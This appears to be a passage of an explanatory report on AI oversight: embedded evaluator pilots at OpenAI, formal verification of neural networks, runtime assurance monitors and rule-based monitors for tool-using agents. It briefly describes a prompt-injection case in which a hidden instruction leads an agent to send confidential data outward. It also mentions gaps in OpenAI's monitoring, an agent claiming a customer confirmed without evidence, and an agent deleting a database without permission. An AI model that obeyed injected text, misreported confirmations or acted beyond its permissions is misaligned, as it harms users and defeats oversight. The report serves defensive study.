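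METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire's assignment is the least like an audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work, which fits because the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be the people whose models it examines.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an assessment in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can see the report before publication and request the removal of confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report would omit any fault found only in those models. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce may tell the public which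 requests OpenAI refused and whether the removals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research has similar rights. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it calls its freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, what employees tell Apollo is harder to use. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or if Apollo could establish it independently, for instance from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

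Critics compared these terms with Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators notice things they have missed. When failures are rare, evaluators can learn as much from one engineer's remark as from thousands of random tests.

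Tomek Korbak, formerly OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two colleagues. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, but that Korbak and one of the others believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to speak to assessors.

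OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved, and that they have a way to obtain formal statements about things they learn informally. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also noted a footnote in which the company admits that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

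The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to speak to most colleagues. But, as Mowshowitz stresses, nobody forced OpenAI to admit outsiders, and it chose credible ones. Transluce's second follow-up assessment, which the two organisations intend to begin in early 2027 with broader access, will be a fair test of whether the first phase was a step towards fulfilling the pledge or a retreat from it.

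For ChatGPT users, what the assessors examine may matter more than how much access they have. OpenAI's first assessments focus mainly on models during training and internal use. They can reveal a dangerous tendency early, but none of the four focuses mainly on how the public product, with its filters, tools and instructions, behaves when customers use it.

### Who controls the auditor's report?

An auditor who finds a deviation must also be free to report it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its sources, two people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators editorial independence the month before.

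Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports, only the removal of confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals. But a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of how a company's monitors work, for example, are valuable to a competitor, but anyone judging whether those monitors would detect a deviation needs them.

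CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier audit, in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, so the terms that Apollo and Transluce obtained in November were an improvement. OpenAI said that it had since repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it relied on in production, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, so the public had only OpenAI's word for them.

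Even when a developer has no formal control over the text and doesn't ask for tact, an auditor who needs an invitation has a reason to be tactful. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting the report.

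An auditor paid by the company it audits depends on that company in a similar way. Transluce avoids this by accepting no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but audits that cover many companies for years will need funding. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work.

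A government could license private auditors and set minimum terms for their access. The record of credit rating agencies is a reason to doubt that a licence would be enough. US regulators recognised the main agencies, but issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. An AI auditor who depended on developers for repeat business would face the same temptation to be lenient.

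The comparison is weaker if a regulator assigns the auditors and pays them from an industry levy, because a lenient auditor would then gain no extra business. A regulator could also test the auditors by planting known faults in some systems, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and mixing in others without planted faults. It could then publish how many of the planted faults each auditor found and how many false alarms it raised.

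## What does formal verification prove about a deployed system?

Even a well-run audit tests only some of the inputs that a system could receive. Formal verification is a mathematical proof about every input in a defined set. For a neural network, the claim has this form:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ in } X, \text{ the output } f(x) \text{ satisfies } P$$

Here $f$ is the network, $X$ is the set of inputs the proof covers, and $P$ is the property the output must have. In the invented hospital, $f$ could be the triage model, $X$ could be every adult with a temperature between 40 and 43 °C, and $P$ could be a score high enough for the fast queue. A proof would cover a 91-year-old with a temperature of 40.3 °C even if no one had tested that case. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output violates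 $P$, or it may run out of time.

### Bounding the output

The simplest proofs track the lowest and highest value that each part of a network can take. Consider a tiny network with two inputs:

$$f(a,b) = \text{ReLU}(2a-b) - \text{ReLU}(a)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $f$ is positive whenever its inputs $a$ and $b$ are close to 1 and 0.5, respectively.

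| Quantity | Inputs free by 0.1 | Inputs free by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| $b$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| ReLU(2a − b) | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| ReLU(a) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Calculated bounds on $f$ | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| True range of $f$ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The lower bound on $f$ is the lowest value of the first term minus the highest value of the second. When the inputs can vary by 0.1, the bound is 0.1, so $f$ is always positive and the proof succeeds. When they can vary by 0.2, the bound is −0.3 and the proof fails, although $f$ is still positive. It fails because the method treats the two terms as independent, and $f$ could reach −0.3 only if $a$ were 0.8 in one term and 1.2 in the other. A failed proof of this kind is therefore not evidence of a fault.

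A verifier can get tighter bounds by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. Both ReLUs receive only positive numbers here, so $f$ simplifies to $a - b$, which gives the true range. The verifier can also split the inputs into smaller pieces and bound each one separately. Five equal slices of the range of $a$ are enough here, because the lowest bound on any slice is 0.02. The most successful verifiers combine these two methods.

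### Why exact answers can take so long

An exact solver can prove any true property if it has unlimited time. Each ReLU is in one of two states, passing its input on or returning zero. Once the solver fixes every ReLU's state, the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard technique called the simplex method can determine whether any input in $X$ breaks $P$. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, which is more than $10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

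*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method to avoid checking most of these combinations. The solver lets some ReLUs have the wrong output while it searches for a counterexample, corrects them one by one, and tries both states of a ReLU only when it has to. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and uses five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft to recommend whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never give that advice if it is close and on a collision course.

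They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as a large family of puzzles for which nobody has found a method that is always fast. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that turn logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a puzzle requires that "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", with 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLU(y − x − z) is 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network can add up one such term for each condition and use further ReLUs to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes the total zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

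This limit applies to the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and others never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each proof.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can handle larger classifiers because it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its best-known guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original input cannot change the winner, because the noisy copies of the two versions would be too similar. The label is safe against any change smaller than the radius:

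$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. With 99.9 per cent confidence, $p_A$ is at least 0.9931, so $p_B$ is at most 0.0069 and $R$ is about 1.23. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers any change to a single value, or a change of about 0.022 to each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture. Using 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to about 1.91. There is also up to a one in 1,000 chance that the sample was misleading and the stated radius is too large.

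The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network alone. If a provider certified the vote but ran the network only once per input to save money, the deployed system would not have the guarantee.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition best shows what is now practical. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026, when the main track had 3,373 problems. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A simple program that its author entered as a baseline solved 46 per cent.

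These percentages don't indicate how often verification would succeed on commercial AI systems, because the participants proposed many of the problems, voted on which to include, and often simplified networks to make verification feasible. The problems do show which networks and properties researchers now try to verify.

| Network | Parameters (learned numbers) | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
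| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is appropriate in defined situations |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value |
| Mid-sized image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to pixels |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

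How hard a network is to verify depends on its design as well as its size. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are harder to verify than simpler networks. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

Low accuracy is a broader problem among networks that developers train to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for six of the best such networks, using 10,000 images and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One classified 83.5 per cent of images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0 per cent that the label was correct and would stay the same if no pixel value changed by more than 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. A wider version of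 the first network classified 85.4 per cent of images correctly, but α,β-CROWN certified only 60.3 per cent. Part of that drop may be because the verifier ran out of time on 14 per cent of images.

Of the systems in the competition, the sentence classifiers are the most similar to a chatbot. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a tiny network then classifies those numbers. Researchers generate paraphrases of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use the verifier to try to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The proof covers the tiny network but not the language model that produces the numbers, and it does not apply to paraphrases that fall outside the box. Ladner and colleagues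 cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, on work towards verifying large GPT models, but the competition included no verification problems about text that a chatbot writes.

Verifiers can be wrong. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from fourth-placed NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such result from the winner. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed if every verifier makes the same mistake. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers and others with counterexamples that are hard to find. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

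### How a correct proof can fail in use

A proof can be correct without covering the properties that matter, because the specification is incomplete. Most of the image properties above require only that small changes to an input do not change the label. A verifier might prove that changing the 84-year-old's temperature by 0.2 °C would not move her to the other queue. But if the system has wrongly put her in the slow queue, the proof shows only that it would make the same mistake at slightly different temperatures. The hospital would rather prove that the system sends urgent patients to the fast queue, but nobody can write a formula for urgency using only age and temperature.

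Inputs may also fall outside $X$. If the new records program sent temperatures in Fahrenheit, a proof for temperatures between 40 and 43 would not apply to a reading of 104. A simple range check can catch this. A proof remains valid under some kinds of drift that would make test results misleading. If the hospital's patients grow older but stay within $X$, the proof still holds for each of them, because it doesn't depend on how common each type of patient is. The specification's minimum of 90 in 100 is a rate, so the system could fall below it as the mix of patients changes.

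The input sets in the competition are often very small. One group of problems, on indoor robot cameras, includes camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a robot's camera would shake if the robot bumped into a door frame.

Proofs about outcomes also need a model of the world. The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the network's advice, but whether two aircraft avoid each other also depends on how they move. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition in which verifiers analyse a network together with the machine it controls. A model of how a machine moves may be wrong, however. In one VNN-COMP problem about keeping a small drone stable, the model of the drone's flight is itself a neural network trained to approximate the physics. A proof about that model is weak evidence of how a real drone will behave in conditions that the model predicts badly.

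Computers also round numbers as they calculate. As a result, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers, and a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order may produce a different output. Jia and Rinard showed that even tiny rounding errors can matter. They searched near the boundary of what a verifier had declared safe and found images that the running network misclassified. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues used a single software version to check counterexamples, but they acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results elsewhere. Developers can reduce the risk by proving the property with a margin larger than the possible error, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding.

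Finally, a proof covers one exact set of weights. Further training or quantisation changes the weights, so the provider must verify the network again. Repeating the verification may not be routine, since the competition includes networks that researchers rewrote to be harder to verify while computing the same function. Proving that the new network stays close to the old one may take less work. If the old output was always at least 0.1 and the new one never differs from it by more than 0.05, the new output is still positive. VNN-LIB 2.0, the problem format introduced in 2026, can express such properties involving two networks.

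### The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending proofs from a network's outputs to their effects on the world. They argue that tests cannot give enough assurance for powerful systems, because testers may miss serious failures and conditions change after the tests. Their approach has three components, which can each be weaker or stronger.

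| Component | Purpose | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of what the AI does | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | A rule in ordinary language that another AI interprets | A complete formal definition written by people |
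| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

For a self-driving car, the world model would include roads, weather and other people's behaviour, and the specification would include avoiding collisions. People are hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of things that each person might do and requiring a plan to be safe in every case. If the set allows pedestrians to leap into the road at any moment, the car may never find a plan that it can prove safe. But if the set only allows them to wait at the kerb, the proof will not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

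The paper accepts that the model will sometimes be wrong and gives a simple way to allow for this. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A plan that a verifier has proved safe for $n$ steps then stays safe in reality with probability of at least:

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, the formula gives about 90 per cent for 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how long a system may run between verifications, and watching for signs that the model is wrong. But developers would have to estimate $\epsilon$ largely from observation, so the guarantee would depend partly on the kind of evidence that Dalrymple and colleagues consider inadequate.

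### Can proofs reach the physical world?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't give strong guarantees about physical events. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By his account, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software.

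Dickson adds that most serious AI risks involve people, whose bodies and minds nobody can model precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine for making DNA will not produce anything harmful. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating years of a human body's life, whereas in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a good model would need detailed data about the body's initial state.

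A commenter on the post objected that this standard is far too strict. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which would not require a simulated body. If the specification listed the forbidden sequences, the machine would only have to compare each order with the list. The objection is fair, but it answers only half of Dickson's argument. The same paper also describes a hypothetical AI that verifies whether the risk from any sequence is below a set limit, and the list would not help with a dangerous sequence that nobody had seen before.

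Dickson points out that even with a valid proof, someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the proof describes the system that is answering. Abraham and Bucknall found the same problem with safety evaluations, and a proof doesn't solve it. Dickson concludes that guarantees would need continuous physical inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that hardware designed to reveal tampering could provide some of this assurance, but a user would still need a trustworthy way to check the hardware remotely.

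Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepted most of Dickson's specific points but argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. An untrusted AI could supply a proof with each design or action, and a simple, trusted program could check the proof. For example, he said, engineers already have precise rules for building safe bridges, and a computer could prove that an AI's design follows them.

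Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4 per cent per decade after engineers had developed a better theory. A proof that a new bridge follows engineering rules is valuable because those rules work. The comparison with AI is helpful, but nobody has similar rules for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

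Another commenter, who supports verified software, pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but that it is much harder to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to describe every way in which the program could harm other systems. Omohundro then explained that he was focused on protecting infrastructure, such as software and hardware, from attack by AI. This aim is more modest and more plausible than proving that a general-purpose AI will behave safely.

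Work since 2024 gives some support to both sides. Omohundro expected AI to greatly reduce the effort that formal methods require. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months, and it was the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results for it. Dickson predicted that modelling and specification would remain the main obstacles, and the competition's small networks and narrow properties are consistent with that prediction.

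### Proving code that an AI wrote

Much of Omohundro's optimism concerns ordinary software rather than neural networks. If an AI writes a program to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, a proof can show that the program is correct for every temperature. The proof is about the finished code, so it holds regardless of how the AI works or whether anyone trusts it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof-checking program may need only a few hundred lines, so people can inspect it closely. They suggest using AI to translate old software into safer programming languages, with a proof that the new version behaves like the original.

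The specification can still be incomplete. Suppose an AI has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. If the AI writes the specification as well as the code, somebody has to check that the specification captures what they wanted.

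Researchers can sometimes turn a neural network's behaviour into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes what the speaker calls a toy example, a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the algorithm as a Python program, and researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. If the hospital could extract a program from its triage model this way, staff could read it and see how heavily it relied on temperature. But a proof about the program would apply only if the hospital used the program in place of the model.

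Verified code would remove many of the bugs that attackers exploit. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, supports using AI to write such code but argues that it cannot replace other work on AI safety. A proof about one program doesn't cover the next program the AI writes or what the AI does with its tools. For example, when Replit's coding agent deleted a database without permission, the command itself may have worked as specified.

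## Can a verified monitor keep an unverified system within safe limits?

Engineers can sometimes make a large neural network safe to use, even if nobody can verify it, by verifying a much smaller monitor. In this approach, called runtime assurance, a complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine. The monitor predicts whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the next action. If it could not, the backup takes over. Runtime assurance therefore acts on what it detects, whereas a drift test or an error chart only raises an alarm.

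The complex controller could be a neural network or a person. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the guarantee does not depend on how that controller works. Engineers can therefore update the controller without repeating the proof.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Researchers named this design the Simplex architecture in 1998, and Lui Sha described its use in aerospace in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The Boeing 777 works on this principle, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its complex controller performs well in a wide range of conditions, while a second controller, based on the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler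 design.

The standards organisation ASTM published a standard for the method, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the revision in *ASTM F3269*. For every condition in which the complex controller will operate, designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or forbid operation in that condition. The monitor and backup must also meet the level of assurance that the complex controller's job requires. One of the worked examples in the revised standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is a machine-learning autopilot.

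### When does the backup have to take over?

A monitor that waits for a machine to break a safety rule will usually act too late. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine within a smaller group of states, called the safe set, from which the backup can always prevent a collision.

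Suppose a driverless vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Its backup brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds. With speed $v$, delay $t$ and braking rate $a$, the distance it needs to stop is:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor must hand over control when the obstacle is 50 metres away. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle travels 2 metres between checks, so a threshold of 52 metres would be safer.

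Even if engineers prove that the monitor applies this formula correctly, the vehicle could still crash. Suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 15 metres. When it reads 50 metres, the obstacle is only 35 metres away. The vehicle covers 10 metres before the brakes engage, has 25 metres left to slow down, and hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. Overestimating the braking rate has a similar effect. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop, so if the monitor takes over at 50 metres, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

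If engineers know how large the sensor's errors can be, they can add a buffer. Taking over at a reading of 65 metres would allow for an overstatement of 15 metres, but the vehicle would stop 15 metres too early whenever the sensor was accurate. Checking that readings fall within a reasonable range would not help, because 50 metres is an ordinary distance. A second copy of the same sensor might share its fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that shared faults are common in learned components and that different algorithms or types of sensor are less likely to fail together.

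The monitor and backup must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them, and the original Simplex design does not protect against this.

The backup doesn't always need a proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In such designs, the monitor simulates the backup's proposed path before accepting the next command. If no new path passes, the machine follows the last one that did. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee still depends on how accurately the simulation represents the aircraft.

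### Shields for programs that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results, so it may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a monitor called a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Engineers supply a simplified model of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, a notation for requirements about what happens over time. An algorithm uses these to build a shield that blocks actions that would break the rule or make breaking it unavoidable.

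For example, the rule might be that a warehouse robot must never run out of charge. The robot uses one unit of charge per step, has 10 units left and is eight steps from its charger. The shield lets it move one step further away, which leaves nine units for a nine-step journey back. It then blocks a second step away, which would leave eight units for a ten-step journey back.

Shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones in all of the paper's experiments, and in most cases they learned better. The main drawback is that shielding requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues write in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that engineers seldom know the environment as well as earlier shields require. Their shield works with a range of possible probabilities, such as a 1 to 5 per cent chance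 that a robot's wheels slip, and keeps the risk of breaking a safety rule below a set limit even in the worst case within that range. The program can learn these ranges from samples, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Some of the best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014. The unverified controller is the pilot. The monitor predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

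Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when Auto GCAS took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither count comes with the number of false or missed activations, so neither gives a detection or false-alarm rate. The laboratory also states that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities occur when pilots fly a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS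 can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 98 per cent figure appears to be an estimate of the system's capability, not a measured fall in deaths.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because avoiding unnecessary activations mattered so much. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, engineers do not count an activation as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the system could avoid the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in that time.

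Pilots can do so, and can also choose a smaller buffer for low flying. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. These limits prevent dangerous interventions but leave some flights unprotected.

### What a chatbot lacks

Auto GCAS meets three conditions for runtime assurance. Engineers can write down what counts as safe, the aircraft can measure its position and speed, and the recovery is safe if it starts in time. All three conditions are hard to meet for a chatbot.

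Whether an answer is harmful may depend on its meaning, facts that the chatbot cannot check and what the user does next. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues write in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that engineers generally cannot define violations precisely for deep learning systems. Monitors therefore have to measure something related, such as how unusual an input is. A proof could show that a monitor correctly compares this measurement with its threshold, but not that unusual inputs lead to harmful answers.

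Narrow rules are easier to enforce. A filter could provably block every 16-digit number to protect payment cards, though it would miss a card number written out in words. The invented hospital could send every patient with very low blood pressure to the fast queue, whatever the model's score. That rule would prevent some of the worst mistakes, but it would not help the 84-year-old without a fever if her other readings looked normal.

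A safe backup is also hard to find. Refusing to answer is reasonable when someone asks how to make a weapon, but it could be dangerous when someone describes a heart attack. Air Canada's chatbot could have used a better backup by showing passengers the airline's fare rules word for word. However, the system would still have to identify which questions were about fares, and using a classifier for this would bring back the uncertainty that the monitor was meant to remove.

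### Enforcing rules on software agents

Software agents are better candidates because they act through tools, so a program can check each action before it takes effect. Blocking an action is often a safe backup too, although stopping halfway through a task can cause problems, for example if an agent has taken a customer's payment but not yet booked the flight.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that checks actions against rules written in the logic language Datalog. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send out private data. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to email someone outside the company. FORGE keeps a record of which earlier events could have influenced each action. One rule blocks any external message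 that depends on both untrusted text and confidential data, so the agent can't send the email. The agent could still email a summary of a public document.

In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks of this kind, FORGE was about as secure as an established method that tracks information flow, and it let agents complete substantially more of their tasks. But its guarantee depends on the rules accurately expressing what the user wants, and on FORGE detecting every action and correctly recording what influenced it.

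Rules that apply to one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most existing defences work this way and proposes adding rules in temporal logic. Such a rule could forbid a large payment unless the user had approved it within the past hour.

A sound rule can still fail if the information it relies on is wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written company policies into checks that use only tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule about customer confirmation just by stating that the customer has confirmed. *ActGov* (2026) lets a language model classify some of the information, such as whether an address came from the user or from an untrusted email, and then applies fixed rules to the result. If the model misclassifies the address, the rules can fail in the same way as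 the braking monitor with the faulty sensor.

### Measured results and costs

Coding agents are harder to monitor because the text of a command may not show what it will do. A command to run a script, for instance, could read any file or contact any website. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holding back its network requests. The monitor tracks which files the command reads and writes. If the rules allow everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

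Tether also labels files by sensitivity. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the report has acquired the inventory's label. The team proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy, including that secret data never reaches the agent through any sequence of allowed actions, however long.

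They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. For comparison, they tested Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews commands. They ran it with its default rules and also with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked, out of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
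| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

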